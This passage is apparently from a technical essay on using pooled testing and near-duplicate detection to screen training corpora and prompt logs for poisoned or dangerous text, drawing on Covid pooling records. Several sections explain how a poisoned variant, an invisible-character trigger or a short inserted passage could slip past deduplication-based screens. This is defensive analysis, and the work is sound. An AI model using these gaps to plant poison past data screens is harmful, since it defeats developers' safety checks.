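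This matters for the larger pools that made clustering worthwhile when tests were perfect. With clusters of m, the best pool size was about √(m/p), so a positive cluster makes up m/√(m/p) = √(mp) of its pool, compared with √p for a lone positive in the best pool for independent items. At 0.1% prevalence, ten copies make up 10% of a pool of 100, while a single positive makes up about 3% of a pool of 32. Positives are therefore √m times as concentrated with clustering as without it, even though the pools are larger.

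Those larger pools can miss isolated positives. Take the earlier corpus of a million items, in which 500 positives form 50 clusters of ten and another 500 have no copies. Suppose the pooled test detects dangerous text only if it makes up at least 3% of the pool. With pools of 32, the test detects all 1,000 positives. A screener who expects clusters of ten and uses pools of 100 finds the clusters but misses nearly all of the isolated items, or about half of all positives.

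### When clustering uses more tests

With perfect tests, pooling related people never took more tests on average in the model of a queue, but with dilution it can take more. *Correlation Improves Group Testing* gives an example with pools of two. In the simplest case, the test always detects two positives but never detects a single one.

Suppose a million items, 10,000 of them positive, are screened in pools of two, and a pool tests positive only when both its items are positive. Under random pooling, this happens with probability 0.01², so about 50 of the 500,000 pools test positive. The screener retests those 100 items and finds 100 positives, using 500,100 tests in total. If every positive instead shares a pool with another, 5,000 pools test positive. The screener then retests 10,000 items and finds all 10,000 positives, 100 times as many, using 510,000 tests, about 2% more.

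In the original example, the test detects a lone positive in a pool with probability q and always detects two positives together. Two positives in separate pools trigger 2q sets of retests on average, while two in the same pool trigger one. Clustering therefore takes more tests whenever q is below one half, at any prevalence.

The same reasoning applies to larger clusters. Let s₁ be the chance that a pool with one positive tests positive, and sₘ the chance for a pool with m positives. Scattering m positives over m pools triggers m × s₁ sets of retests on average, and grouping them in one pool triggers sₘ. Clustering therefore saves retests only if sₘ is less than m × s₁. If the test detects a lone positive 5% of the time and a group of ten 90% of the time, grouping the ten raises the expected number of flagged pools from 0.5 to 0.9 and the expected number of positives in them from 0.5 to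 9.

These extra retests are worthwhile because they all go to pools that contain positives. The result mainly shows that the number of tests is a poor guide when designs differ in sensitivity. *Statistical Modeling for Practical Pooled Testing During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Comess, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a faulty test that always reads negative would lead to the fewest tests of all.

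### Positives found per test

Wan, Zhang and Frazier propose dividing the number of positives found by the number of tests used, counting both pooled tests and retests. If relative cost counts tests per item, this is

positives found per test = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ relative cost

In the pool of two above, random pooling finds about one positive per 5,000 tests and clustered pooling finds one per 51.

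Their second theorem states that as prevalence approaches zero, clustered pooling finds at least 1/(1 + δ) times as many positives per test as random pooling. Among flagged pools that contain positives, δ is the number in which individual tests would miss every positive, divided by the number in which they would find at least one. The guarantee is therefore weak only if individual tests often miss every positive in a correctly flagged pool.

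The proof splits the tests used per positive found into pooled tests and retests. Clustered pooling needs no more pooled tests per positive than random pooling, because its sensitivity is at least as high. Under random pooling, a flagged pool contains one positive when positives are very rare, so k retests find at most one. Under clustered pooling, k retests find at least one unless all of them fail, and δ measures how often all of them fail.

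If the test is positive exactly when the load exceeds a fixed threshold, δ is zero and clustered pooling is never worse than random pooling. A pool's average load cannot exceed the highest load among its members, so if the pool tests positive, at least one member would too. Wan, Zhang and Frazier calculate that δ is also close to zero for a realistic PCR test. In their simulations, with the best pool size for each method, clustered pooling needed 14.8% fewer tests than random pooling to find the same number of positives at 0.1% prevalence, and 7.4% fewer at 10%.

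A language model could violate this condition. It might flag a pool containing ten copies of a faintly suspicious sentence because of the repetition, but pass each copy on its own. The screener would then retest each item in the pool and find nothing. One remedy would be to show the model the repeated copies together again at the second stage, instead of testing each item alone.

The new measure suits a screener with more text than its test budget can cover, such as a team that checks part of a prompt log each day. The number of positives found is then the test budget multiplied by the positives found per test. The measure also suits a screen whose hits prevent further harm, as when a health agency isolates infected people or an operator bans abusive accounts.

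The number of positives found per test can mislead someone who has to clean a whole training corpus. In the example with 500 isolated positives, pools of 100 take 10,000 pooled tests and about 5,000 retests to find 500 positives, or one per 30 tests. Clustered pools of 32 take about 31,000 pooled tests and 18,000 retests to find all 1,000, or one per 49 tests. Pools of 100 look better on this measure and on tests per item, but they leave half the poison in the corpus. A screener should first set a minimum sensitivity, then choose the design that meets it with the fewest tests.

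The measure also counts every copy as a separate find, which may be the wrong unit. Suppose a pooled test detects a lone copy 30% of the time. If random pooling spreads ten copies across ten pools, the test finds only three on average. But if its errors are independent, it finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, and a search for near-duplicates can then find the rest. Clustered pooling tests all ten copies together, at a higher concentration but only once, so a miss loses all of them. If the screener searches for near-duplicates of every hit, random pooling may therefore find as many clusters as clustered pooling. This argument is weaker if the errors depend on the text itself, because the test would then make the same mistake in every pool.

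### When correlation also raises prevalence

Comess and colleagues report larger gains from correlation, but their comparison is less useful for deciding how to arrange a fixed collection. In their model, each member of a pool catches the virus outside the group with probability π, and each person infected this way passes it to each other member with probability τ. The benchmark sets τ to zero. Raising τ makes infections more correlated, but it also creates more of them. The prevalence in a pool of n people becomes

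1 − (1 − π)(1 − πτ)^(n−1)

For pools of 20 in which π is 0.2% and τ is 38%, a rate typical of spouses, they find that sensitivity is 31% higher than in the benchmark. Sensitivity here is the chance that a pool containing a positive tests positive. But by the formula, prevalence also rises, from 0.2% to about 1.6%. Wan, Zhang and Frazier object that a comparison of pooling methods should hold prevalence constant.

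The objection is right, and it matters because higher prevalence alone puts more positives in the same pool. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a positive in a random pool of 20 has about a 4% chance of sharing it with another positive, and at 1.6% the chance is about 27%. A fair benchmark would therefore include some of the benefit attributed to correlation in the model. For text, the results from Comess and colleagues apply to adding copies of a poisoned document to a pool, not to rearranging the copies already in a corpus.

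Their results illustrate how better detection leads to more retests. In the model, the number of pools containing positives is the same at every value of τ, because a member must catch the infection outside before it can spread to the others. With perfect detection, the number of tests would therefore stay the same. In their simulations with π at 0.2% and pools of 20, the number of tests rises from 7.4% to 8.0% of the number needed for individual testing as τ rises from 1.2% to 38%, only because the test detects more of the pools that contain positives.

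### The cost of false alarms

Both papers assume that the test never flags a clean pool. Wan, Zhang and Frazier defend the assumption by citing a false-alarm rate of 0.01% for PCR, which would add less than 0.0001 tests per person, a negligible amount when screening already takes about 0.2. Screening text for something far rarer should take far fewer tests per text, so the same false-alarm rate would increase the total by a larger proportion. The rate itself may also be much higher for text, because a harmless chemistry lesson may have a lot in common with instructions for a weapon, while a sample without virus contains nothing for PCR to detect.

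Putting false alarms back into Dorfman's formula takes one more term. Let s be the chance that a pool containing a positive tests positive, and f the chance that a clean pool does. An item needs a retest if its pool tests positive for either reason, so

relative cost = 1/k + s × P(pool has a positive) + f × P(pool is clean)

For the earlier log of a billion items with a thousand positives, pools of 1,000 required a million pooled tests and about a million retests. If f is 1%, the test also flags about 10,000 clean pools, adding about ten million retests. The total rises from 0.2% to 1.2% of the tests needed to check every item individually. At one cent a test, the cost rises from $20,000 to $120,000.

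Clustering the positives removes almost none of these extra tests. If the positives come in clusters of ten and each cluster shares a pool, the retests in pools with positives fall from a million to 100,000. The ten million retests caused by false alarms remain, so the total falls only from 12.0 million to 11.1 million tests. Even if all the positives fitted into one pool, the screener would need about 11 million tests. False alarms cause more retests than scattered positives do whenever f exceeds roughly pk, which is only 0.1% in this example.

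Clustering can still help by raising sensitivity. Suppose the pooled test detects only 30% of scattered positives because of dilution, but 90% of positives in clusters of ten. Both cases take about 11 million tests, so clustering triples the number of positives found per test.

Changing the pool size does not help if f is the same at every size. The false-alarm term then adds about f to the relative cost, and the best pool size stays close to 1/√p. But larger pools may cause more false alarms, since they hold more text that could confuse the test. Suppose each clean item triggers a false alarm in its pool with probability a, independently of the others. For small p and a, and a test that misses nothing, the relative cost is then about

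1/k + (p + a)k

This is the approximation for perfect tests with p replaced by p + a, so the best pool size is about 1/√(p + a). If a is one in 100,000, pools of 1,000 have a false-alarm rate of about 1%, as before. The best pools now hold only about 300 items and reduce the expected number of tests to 0.66% of the number needed to test every item separately. A screener should therefore measure the false-alarm rate at several pool sizes before choosing one. Lowering the threshold for flagging a pool to make up for dilution will usually raise f.

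Some false alarms survive the second stage. In the log with a 1% false-alarm rate, the screener retests about 11 million clean items. If individual tests also flag 1% of clean items, independently of the pooled result, about 110,000 harmless items will be flagged, alongside at most a thousand dangerous ones. Testing every item individually would have flagged ten million harmless ones. This reduction depends on the errors in the two stages being independent. Wan, Zhang and Frazier attribute false positives mainly to contamination that affects each test separately. But if something in a harmless text causes a language model to misclassify it, the retest will often repeat the mistake.

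### Harmless lookalikes in clusters

The cause of the false alarms also determines whether clustering can reduce the number of extra tests they lead to. Duplicates in harmless text made little difference with perfect tests, but they can make a large difference when the harmless text itself sets off the test.

Suppose all the false alarms in the log come from 10,000 copies of one harmless text, perhaps a widely shared safety notice that resembles instructions for making a poison. Random pooling scatters the copies over nearly 10,000 pools and causes about ten million retests, while clustered pooling fits them into about ten pools and causes about 10,000 retests. The table compares this case with the others, assuming the pooled test finds every positive.

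| Billion-item log, 1,000 positives, pools of 1,000 | Tests | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 2.0 million | 0.20% |
| 1% of clean pools flagged, positives scattered | 12.0 million | 1.20% |
| 1% of clean pools flagged, positives in clusters of ten | 11.1 million | 1.11% |
| 10,000 lookalikes in clusters of ten, each cluster in one pool | 3.0 million | 0.30% |
| 10,000 copies of one lookalike, grouped in about ten pools | 2.0 million | 0.20% |

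Clustering the lookalikes can save far more retests than clustering the positives, because there are ten times as many lookalikes. Even clusters of ten remove nine tenths of the wasted retests. Dilution can reduce this saving. If the test usually misses a lone lookalike in a pool of 1,000, random pooling causes fewer false alarms to begin with, and grouping the copies may make them detectable. The earlier rule applies to lookalikes too, so grouping m of them saves retests only if a pool containing all m is less than m times as likely to be flagged as a pool containing one.

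Clustering saves no tests if the lookalikes all differ from one another, or if the errors are random and unrelated to the text. Random false alarms can also be reduced by repeating the pooled test on every flagged pool before testing its members. In the log, this takes about 11,000 extra tests and cuts the number of flagged clean pools from 10,000 to about 100, so the total falls from 12 million tests to 2.1 million. The second test may also miss some real positives, and it does little about lookalikes, which would probably trigger it too.

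## Removing copies first: one representative against a pool of copies

Clustered pooling still tests every copy of a text. A screener who knows which items are copies could instead pool one representative from each cluster and apply each representative's result to the rest of its cluster. *Group Testing with a Graph Infection Spread Model* (Arasli and Ulukus, 2021) proposed this for disease. In its model, an infection reaches everyone in a cluster, so the method makes mistakes only when it gets the clusters wrong. For text, the screener has to find the copies without much work, and the copies in a cluster have to share the same status.

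### How software finds near-duplicates

The simplest method finds only identical texts. It computes a hash of each document, a short number that depends on every character, and treats documents with the same hash as copies. The pipeline in *CORTEX* (2026) first standardises characters and spacing and deletes invisible characters, then computes a 128-bit hash and keeps the first document with each hash. Changing one word changes the hash, so this method misses edited copies. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, among 13,197 real chatbot prompts, exact matching flagged 5.8% as duplicates and MinHash, a looser method, flagged 31.3%.

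MinHash compares texts by the short runs of words they share, called shingles. Take two sentences:

- Keep the valve closed while the pump is running
- Keep the valve open while the pump is running

Each sentence contains eight overlapping word pairs, called shingles. The two sentences share six shingles and have ten different shingles in total. Their Jaccard similarity is the shared number divided by the total, which is 6/10, or 0.6.

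Comparing the full sets for every pair of documents would take too long, so MinHash reduces each document to a short signature. A hash function gives every shingle an effectively random number, and the software records the lowest number in each document. The two sentences get the same lowest number exactly when the lowest of the ten shingles is one of the six they share, which happens with probability 0.6. The share of hash functions on which two documents agree is therefore an estimate of their Jaccard similarity. Suppose six functions give these results:

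| Hash function | Lowest shingle in the "closed" sentence | Lowest shingle in the "open" sentence | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the pump | the pump | A |
| 2 | keep the | valve open | A |
| 3 | is running | is running | B |
| 4 | while the | while the | B |
| 5 | closed while | pump is | C |
| 6 | the valve | the valve | C |

The sentences agree on four functions out of six, which gives an estimate of 0.67.

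Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids comparing every pair of signatures. It divides each signature into bands and looks only at documents that agree on an entire band. The two sentences agree on all of band B, so they become a candidate pair. With b bands of r functions each, documents with similarity J become candidates with probability

1 − (1 − J^r)^b

which is 74% for the two sentences. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a large public web corpus, uses five-word shingles and 14 bands of eight functions. Documents then match 56% of the time at a similarity of 0.7, 92% at 0.8 and 98.8% at 0.85. More functions give a sharper cut-off. With 9,000 of them, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reaches 99.4% at 0.8, while the formula gives only about 30% at 0.7.

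Some pipelines check candidate pairs before accepting them. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) computes each pair's true Jaccard similarity, then its edit similarity, and requires both to exceed 0.8. The last step groups matching pairs into clusters. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) puts two documents in the same cluster if any chain of matches connects them, so a representative may be quite unlike some members of its cluster. A screener who plans to apply the representative's verdict to its copies should require every copy to match the representative directly.

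Word overlap cannot catch a thorough rewording. Software can look for these with embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network produces from documents. Documents with similar meanings should get similar vectors. *ManufactuBERT* (Armingaud and Besançon, 2025) splits long documents into chunks of 512 tokens, averages the chunks' vectors, and removes documents whose average is too close to another's. Averaging suits its goal of avoiding training on redundant text, but it is risky for a safety screen. A dangerous passage confined to one chunk of 20 moves the average by only a twentieth of the change in that chunk's vector.

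### What finding the copies costs

MinHash takes far less computing than a call to a large model. *SEDD* (Son, Kim and Lee, 2025) deduplicated 365 million web documents in about 26 minutes on 32 GPUs, or roughly 7,400 documents per GPU per second. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter language model classified 1.4 documents per GPU per second. By these figures, checking a document for copies takes about 0.02% as much GPU time as testing it with the model. The ratio is rough because the two projects used different hardware and documents, but a tenfold error would not change the conclusion.

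Testing with a smaller model narrows the gap between the cost of removing copies and the cost of testing. *Essential-Web* also trained a half-billion-parameter model to imitate the large one, and it classified 70 documents per GPU per second. MinHash then costs about 1% as much as a test. A variant that could also supply a reusable embedding reached 189 documents per second. Embedding a document with it would cost about 0.7% as much as a call to the large model, or 37% as much as a call to the small one. These percentages matter because pooling can reduce testing to less than 1% of its usual cost.

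Prompt logs pose a further problem because new items arrive every day. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) keeps a permanent index on disk and checks each new batch against everything seen before. It processed 2.5 billion documents in about five hours on eight machines. An operator with such an index could reuse old verdicts on new copies.

### Three ways to screen the same clusters

The expected number of tests follows from Dorfman's formula if we assume, as before, that the items form clusters of m identical copies, a share p of the clusters is positive, and the test never errs.

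Testing one representative from each cluster of m copies individually takes 1/m tests per item. Pooling all the copies, with whole clusters in the same pool, takes about 2√(p/m) tests per item, as derived earlier. The screener can also pool the representatives. They are independent and have prevalence p, so this takes about 2√p tests per representative, or 2√p/m per original item.

| Method | Relative cost | At p = 0.1% and m = 10 | Tests for a million items |
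|---|---|---|---|
| Test each representative | 1/m | 10% | 100,000 |
| Pool all the copies | 2√(p/m) | 2.0% | 20,000 |
| Pool the representatives | 2√p/m | 0.63% | 6,300 |

When copies share a status, pooling them takes √m times as many tests as collapsing the clusters before pooling, because 2√(p/m) divided by 2√p/m is √m. In this example, collapsing first takes about a third as many tests. Testing the representatives individually takes fewer tests than pooling the copies only when m exceeds 1/(4p), which is 250 copies at a prevalence of 0.1%.

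The derivation also applies to real clusters, which vary in size. Let N be the number of items, C the number of clusters (counting each unique item as a cluster of one), and D the number of positive clusters. When positives are rare, pools of k representatives take about C/k + Dk tests, or 2√(CD) at the best pool size. Pooling the copies takes about 2√(ND) tests. Collapsing each cluster to one representative therefore divides the number of tests by √(N/C), the square root of the average cluster size across the whole corpus.

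Most of the saving from removing copies first comes from duplicates in harmless text, which made almost no difference to clustered pooling. If a million items include 1,000 positives in clusters of ten and every harmless item is unique, removing copies eliminates only 900 items, and clustered pooling and pooling the representatives both take about 20,000 tests. If the harmless items also come in groups of ten, pooling the representatives takes 6,300 tests.

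Collapsing copies into one representative does not make dilution worse, provided the screener adjusts the pool size. One positive among ten representatives makes up 10% of its pool, the same share as ten copies among 100 items. Both designs need the same number of pools, because there are a tenth as many representatives as items and each pool is a tenth the size. But a positive pool needs ten retests instead of 100, so the total number of tests falls from 2.0% to 1.1% of the number needed to test every item individually.

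The tests saved by removing copies could be used to screen the representatives more than once. This would help because missing a positive representative means missing its whole cluster. At the best pool sizes, pooling the representatives three times would take 1.9% of the tests needed to check every text individually, slightly less than pooling the copies once. If each round independently misses 30% of positives, all three miss only 2.7%. The rounds would probably need different models or prompts for their errors to be anywhere near independent.

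The case for collapsing is even stronger when a model has to read every word, because pooling then doesn't reduce the reading. Collapsing still cuts it to a tenth, and testing each representative individually requires the least reading of the three methods.

### What deduplication leaves for clustered pooling

The savings from collapsing clusters and from clustered pooling do not multiply. After collapsing, each cluster contributes one item, so there are no copies left to put in the same pool.

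Deduplication software misses some copies, so some of the remaining items are still correlated. Suppose a cluster has one representative and nine copies, each with a similarity of 0.8 to the representative. With FineWeb's settings, the software misses each copy about 8% of the time, so the cluster of ten shrinks to about 1.7 items on average. Sorting the remaining items so that related ones share a pool could then reduce the number of tests by at most a factor of about √1.7, a reduction of less than a quarter.

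Narrow deduplication leaves more correlation among the remaining texts. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined sequences repeated 32 times in The Pile, a public training corpus, and found that a tenth of them also had more than 32 inexact copies, all of which exact matching would leave in place. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a corpus of old Polish books, notes that a clean transcription and a machine-read scan in period spelling share so little wording that MinHash cannot match them.

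A corpus labeled "deduplicated" can still contain many copies. The FineWeb project deduplicated each snapshot of the web separately, so copies remained across snapshots. When Armingaud and Besançon applied MinHash and embeddings to a whole set of 21 million FineWeb documents about manufacturing, only about 4.5 million remained. If every removed document had the same status as the copy that was kept, testing only the kept documents would cut the number of pooled tests by more than half. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more thorough pipeline that applies exact hashing, then MinHash, then the removal of repeated passages, so a screener who receives its output should expect little benefit from clustered pooling.

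### Prevalence by item and by cluster

Collapsing also changes the relevant prevalence from item prevalence, the share of all items that are positive, to cluster prevalence, the share of clusters that are positive. The two are equal when positive and harmless clusters have the same average size, as in the derivation above, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

Suppose a collection of a million items has 1,000 positives, an item prevalence of 0.1%, and its harmless items form clusters of ten. If the positives form ten clusters of 100, cluster prevalence is only about 0.01%, the best pool size is about 100 representatives, and screening takes about 2,000 tests. If the positives are all unique, cluster prevalence is about 1%, the best pool size is about ten, and screening takes about 20,000 tests. Choosing the pool size from item prevalence would give the wrong size in both cases.

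Cluster prevalence determines how many tests the screen needs, but item prevalence is usually a better measure of harm. If a poisoned document has 100 copies in the training data, the model trains on it 100 times, and 100 copies of a dangerous prompt may come from 100 users. Screeners therefore need to record cluster sizes. The pipeline in *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) keeps one representative of each cluster with a weight based on the cluster's size, or optionally keeps every copy and labels it with its cluster and the cluster's size. Screeners can calculate both measures of prevalence exactly from the labels, but not from the weights, because the pipeline caps the weights of very large clusters.

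### When one copy is different

Collapsing near-copies into one representative can fail badly when only some of them are poisoned or dangerous. Suppose an attacker adds a poisoned passage to one of ten copies of a harmless page. A representative chosen at random is clean 90% of the time, and the screener then clears the poisoned copy without testing it. An error-free test of a pool containing all ten copies always catches it.

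Nikolopoulos, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues (2020), in *Group testing for connected communities*, give the general formula for families in which only some members are infected. If b of the m members are positive and the screener tests r of them at random, the chance of including at least one positive is

1 − C(m − b, r) / C(m, r)

where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r members from m. With one positive among ten, testing two representatives catches it 20% of the time and testing five catches it half the time. With five positives among ten, two representatives are enough 78% of the time.

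If every positive is a lone variant in a cluster of ten, collapsing is no better than screening a random tenth of the corpus. In a corpus of a million items with a prevalence of 0.1%, pooling every item takes about 63,000 tests and finds all 1,000 positives. Pooling only the representatives takes 6,300 tests and finds about 100, which is the same number of positives per test, but it wrongly clears about 900 dangerous items. If only 5% of positives are lone variants and the rest fill whole clusters, collapsing misses 4.5% of positives, which may be acceptable.

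Nikolopoulos and colleagues avoid these misses by using the representatives' results only to decide how to test the rest of the family. They test the members individually if the representatives are positive, and in pools with other families if not. With accurate tests, this finds everyone who is infected. For text, it would mean screening the copies too, which would lose most of the saving from removing them.

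A missed variant does no harm if the developer deletes the copies and trains only on the representatives, because the model is then never trained on an untested text. It can still do harm if the copies stay in the corpus, or if the items are prompts from different users. Keeping the longest document in each cluster as the representative, as the *Wieszcz-XIX* pipeline does, can help catch poisoned variants. A page with an added passage is normally longer than the original, so the poisoned version would be the one tested, although an attacker could get around this by cutting harmless text elsewhere in the page.

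A positive result for a representative can also mislead, because some copies of a poisoned page may be harmless. *AC-DC* (2020) outlines a scheme in which the laboratory tests every member of a family whose representative is positive. Doing the same for text adds p(m − 1)/m tests per item, which raises the number of tests in the earlier example only from 0.63% to 0.72% of the number of items.

Meta already extends positive verdicts to copies, though for images rather than text. Once fact-checkers judge an image about the coronavirus misleading, Meta's software finds and labels near-identical copies, which may number in the thousands or millions. A matching error there puts a warning on a harmless image or leaves a copy unlabelled. Extending negative verdicts to copies is riskier, because an error exempts a dangerous item from testing.

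### Choosing how similar is similar enough

A lower similarity threshold makes clusters larger and the screen cheaper, but lets more text hide inside them. The trade-off can be calculated for a passage inserted into a 1,000-word page. The original page has 996 five-word shingles, and the insertion breaks four of them. If the passage is w words long, the two versions share 992 shingles out of 1,000 + w different ones, so their similarity is

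992 / (1,000 + w)

| Similarity threshold | Longest inserted passage that still counts as a copy |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 240 words |
| 0.90 | 102 words |
| 0.95 | 44 words |
| 0.99 | 2 words |

A 240-word passage can hold a set of instructions, and a trigger phrase may need only two words. Raising the threshold means more tests: if it splits every cluster of ten into two clusters of five, pooling the representatives takes tests equal to 1.3% of the number of texts, instead of 0.63%. Even exact hashing can be too loose if the software cleans the text first. *CORTEX*'s pipeline, for example, would merge two pages that differ only in an invisible character used as a trigger.

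Embeddings can also give texts with opposite meanings a high similarity score. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found that changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left a similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical. A standard filter for redundant documents, with a threshold of 0.95, dropped the contradicting text 20% to 90% of the time. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of texts per category, but the explanation is convincing. People usually change only a word or two to reverse an instruction, but nearly all the words to restate it.

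Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that if a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, every threshold that accepts the right match also accepts the wrong one.

The closest measurements of reused verdicts come from semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and reuse them for similar questions. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) replayed about 210,000 requests and found that a loose similarity threshold gave wrong answers to 11% to 34% of them. A human check suggested that labeling errors in the benchmark inflated these rates. A safety screen should also make far fewer mistakes than a cache, because two questions that need different answers are usually both harmless.

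Xin and Abouelseoud also tested having a small model check borderline matches before the cache reused an answer. At the same error rate, a perfect checker would have raised the share of requests answered from the cache by 20 to 28 percentage points. An off-the-shelf model gained at most about three points on one benchmark and did worse than the plain threshold on the other. After training on labelled matches from each dataset, the checker beat the threshold at all 18 settings they compared. A text screen could use such a checker to decide which copies need their own test, but training it would require labelled pairs of near-copies that differ in status, and dangerous examples of such pairs may be scarce.

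Another option is to compare each copy with its representative word by word and test only the passages that differ, with enough surrounding text to make sense of them. This would catch an inserted paragraph or a reversed instruction, and the model would process far less text than if it tested every copy in full. The more the copies differ, the more text there is to test, so this method suits lightly edited pages better than documents that share only a template.

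## Records from disease laboratories that pooled related samples

During the Covid-19 pandemic, some laboratories put samples from relatives in the same pool. They couldn't test one family member and apply the result to the rest, because one sibling may be infected and another not. Their records show how many tests clustered pooling saved with real infections and imperfect tests.

### The Jerusalem laboratory

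The best record comes from Hadassah Medical Center in Jerusalem. *Lessons from applied large-scale pooling* (Barak, Ben-Ami and colleagues, 2021) covers five months in which its laboratory screened 133,816 samples in 17,945 pools. Over 95% of the samples came from people without symptoms, such as hospital staff and nursing-home residents. The laboratory tested most patients with symptoms individually. It switched between pools of eight and five, based mainly on how many pooled samples had been positive the week before. It used 76% fewer tests than individual testing would have needed.

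Ordinary pooling accounts for most of that saving. At the prevalences the laboratory observed, Dorfman's formula predicts about 37,100 tests, a saving of 72%. The laboratory used 32,466, about 13% fewer than predicted. The table's expected numbers of positive pools come from the formula, and its other figures come from Barak and colleagues.

| | Pools of eight | Pools of five |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 117,576 | 16,240 |
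| Prevalence | 1.695% | 5.8% |
| Samples per test if independent | 3.96 | 2.19 |
| Samples per test in practice | 4.59 | 2.38 |
| Positive pools expected if independent | 1,879 | 834 |
| Positive pools in practice | 1,367 | 717 |

To check whether luck could explain this result, Barak and colleagues simulated random pooling 100,000 times at each pool size. Random pooling had a less than 0.001% chance of doing as well as the laboratory with pools of eight, and about a 0.6% chance with pools of five.

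Their explanation is that samples arrived in batches from colleges, nursing homes and groups of health workers. The laboratory pooled them as they arrived, so relatives and roommates often shared a pool. Their counts imply that pools of eight with at least one positive sample contained about 1.5 positives on average, compared with 1.06 if infections had been independent.

Changes in prevalence over time would also make the formula overestimate the number of tests, because it uses one average for the whole period. The formula predicts 25.3% as many tests as individual testing, and the laboratory needed 21.8%. Changes in prevalence cannot explain all of that difference. Weekly prevalence ranged from 0 to 7.8%. Even if every week had been at one of those two extremes, with the same overall average, random pools of eight would have needed 22.9% as many tests as individual testing. If prevalence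 had swung between 0.2% and 3.2%, they would have needed 24.7%.

The clustering was far from complete. If the positives had filled whole pools of eight, the laboratory would have needed 14.2% as many tests as individual testing requires. The actual clustering gave a little under a third of the extra reduction in tests that complete clustering would have given at that pool size.

### Weak positives that shared a pool with strong ones

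The Jerusalem record also has evidence on sensitivity. PCR roughly doubles the viral genetic material in each cycle, and a sample's cycle threshold is the number of cycles before the virus becomes detectable, so a higher threshold means less virus. Mixing one positive sample with seven clean ones dilutes it eightfold, which should raise the threshold by three cycles, since 2³ = 8. Barak and colleagues measured a rise of 2.9 cycles across 902 pools with a single positive sample.

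The test stops at 40 cycles, so pools of eight should miss samples with thresholds above 37. The laboratory still found many of these weak samples, typically in pools that also contained a strong positive. The strong sample made the pool positive, and individual retests revealed the weak one, which Barak and colleagues call a "hitchhiker". This mechanism underlies the theorem in *Correlation Improves Group Testing* that clustering does not reduce sensitivity when positives are rare.

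The laboratory also checked for missed positives, which the hitchhikers don't reveal. It retested 1,109 samples from 139 negative pools and found one positive, so 99.91% of those negative results were correct. But about 119,000 samples were in negative pools. At the same rate, the laboratory would have missed about 108 positives while finding 2,929, a sensitivity of about 96% relative to individual testing. Because this estimate is based on only one miss, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 83% to nearly 100%.

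### Differences between batches and grouping within them

Clustering could have saved tests in Jerusalem in two ways. Some batches had many more infections than others, which leaves more pools free of positives even if staff shuffle each batch before pooling. Positives may also have been close together within a batch, which saves tests only if staff pool the samples in order. Landolfi and Lall's reanalysis of the data separates these two effects.

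The data did not record which samples had arrived together, so the researchers inferred it. They kept only pools of eight with complete results, ordered them by the time of the PCR run, and divided them into 1,410 batches of 80 samples, a common batch size at the laboratory. This left 112,800 samples with a prevalence of 1.62%. They then calculated how many tests pooling would require with the samples in their original order and with the samples shuffled within each batch. The test counts below follow from their results.

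| Pools of eight | Samples per test | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 4.04 | 27,900 |
| Real batches, shuffled within each batch | 4.38 | 25,800 |
| Real batches, original order | 4.71 | 23,900 |

Differences between batches therefore saved about 2,200 tests, and the order within batches saved another 1,800. Their exchangeable model, which ignores order within a batch, also predicts 4.38 samples per test. They fitted the model to the number of positives in these same batches, which shuffling does not change, so the match is not independent confirmation.

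The split between the two effects is approximate. If an inferred batch combined samples from a college and a nursing home, shuffling would have mixed them, and a difference between institutions would count as grouping within a batch. Landolfi and Lall got similar results with other ways of forming batches, so this is less of a worry. They attribute the second gain to intentional pooling by the laboratory, but the data are not enough to tell deliberate sorting from families handing in their samples together.

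In the model, the best pool size was ten instead of eight, as the theory of correlated samples would suggest. Pools of ten screened 4.48 samples per test with shuffled batches and 4.75 in the original order. Landolfi and Lall do not consider the difference between 4.75 and 4.71 significant. Both of those figures are above the 4.59 that the laboratory reported, because the reanalysis leaves out retests of pools in which every sample turned out negative.

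### Other laboratories

Other records show weaker clustering. *The Cornell COVID-19 Testing Laboratory* is the most useful for comparison because it gives the number of positives in each positive pool. Between August 2020 and April 2022, Cornell tested 370,839 pools, nearly all containing five samples. It found one positive in 9,968 pools, two in 1,430 and three or more in 125.

These counts give a prevalence of about 0.71%. If infections had been independent, about 13,000 pools would have contained positives, but only about 11,500 did. Clustering therefore reduced the total number of tests by less than 2%, even before allowing for changes in prevalence over time. Most of the tests were pooled tests, and clustering cannot reduce their number unless the pools get larger. By Dorfman's formula, pools of 12 would have needed 16.6% as many tests as individual testing even with independent infections,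 compared with about 23% for Cornell's pools of five.

In Galicia, Spain, a robot put consecutive samples into different pools, roughly the opposite of what the Jerusalem laboratory did. It drew up eight samples at a time and released each into a different tube. *Assessment of the Effective Sensitivity of SARS-CoV-2 Sample Pooling* (Cabrera Alvargonzalez, Larrañaga and colleagues, 2024) reports on 887,926 saliva samples in 56,126 of these pools. Pools with at least one positive sample contained 1.21 positives on average. The average would have been about 1.05 if infections had been independent and all pools the same size.

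The excess over independence was thus smaller than in Jerusalem, which fits the idea that splitting up neighbours loses some of the benefit. But the programmes also differed in other ways. Galicia excluded people who knew they had been in close contact with a case, and the laboratory cut its pool size from 20 samples to five for groups with prevalence above 2%.

*Pooled RT-qPCR testing for SARS-CoV-2 surveillance in schools* reports a trial in which few pools contained more than one case. The trial combined 21,978 swabs from students into 2,218 pooled tests. Retesting identified a case in 32 positive pools, and 29 of those had only one case. Students took tests two or three times a week, which may have caught many infections before they spread. The trial was randomised, but it did not compare different ways of forming pools.

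The table compares the four programmes. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts, and a larger gap between them means stronger clustering.

| Programme | Prevalence | Positives per pool with any, observed | Same, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
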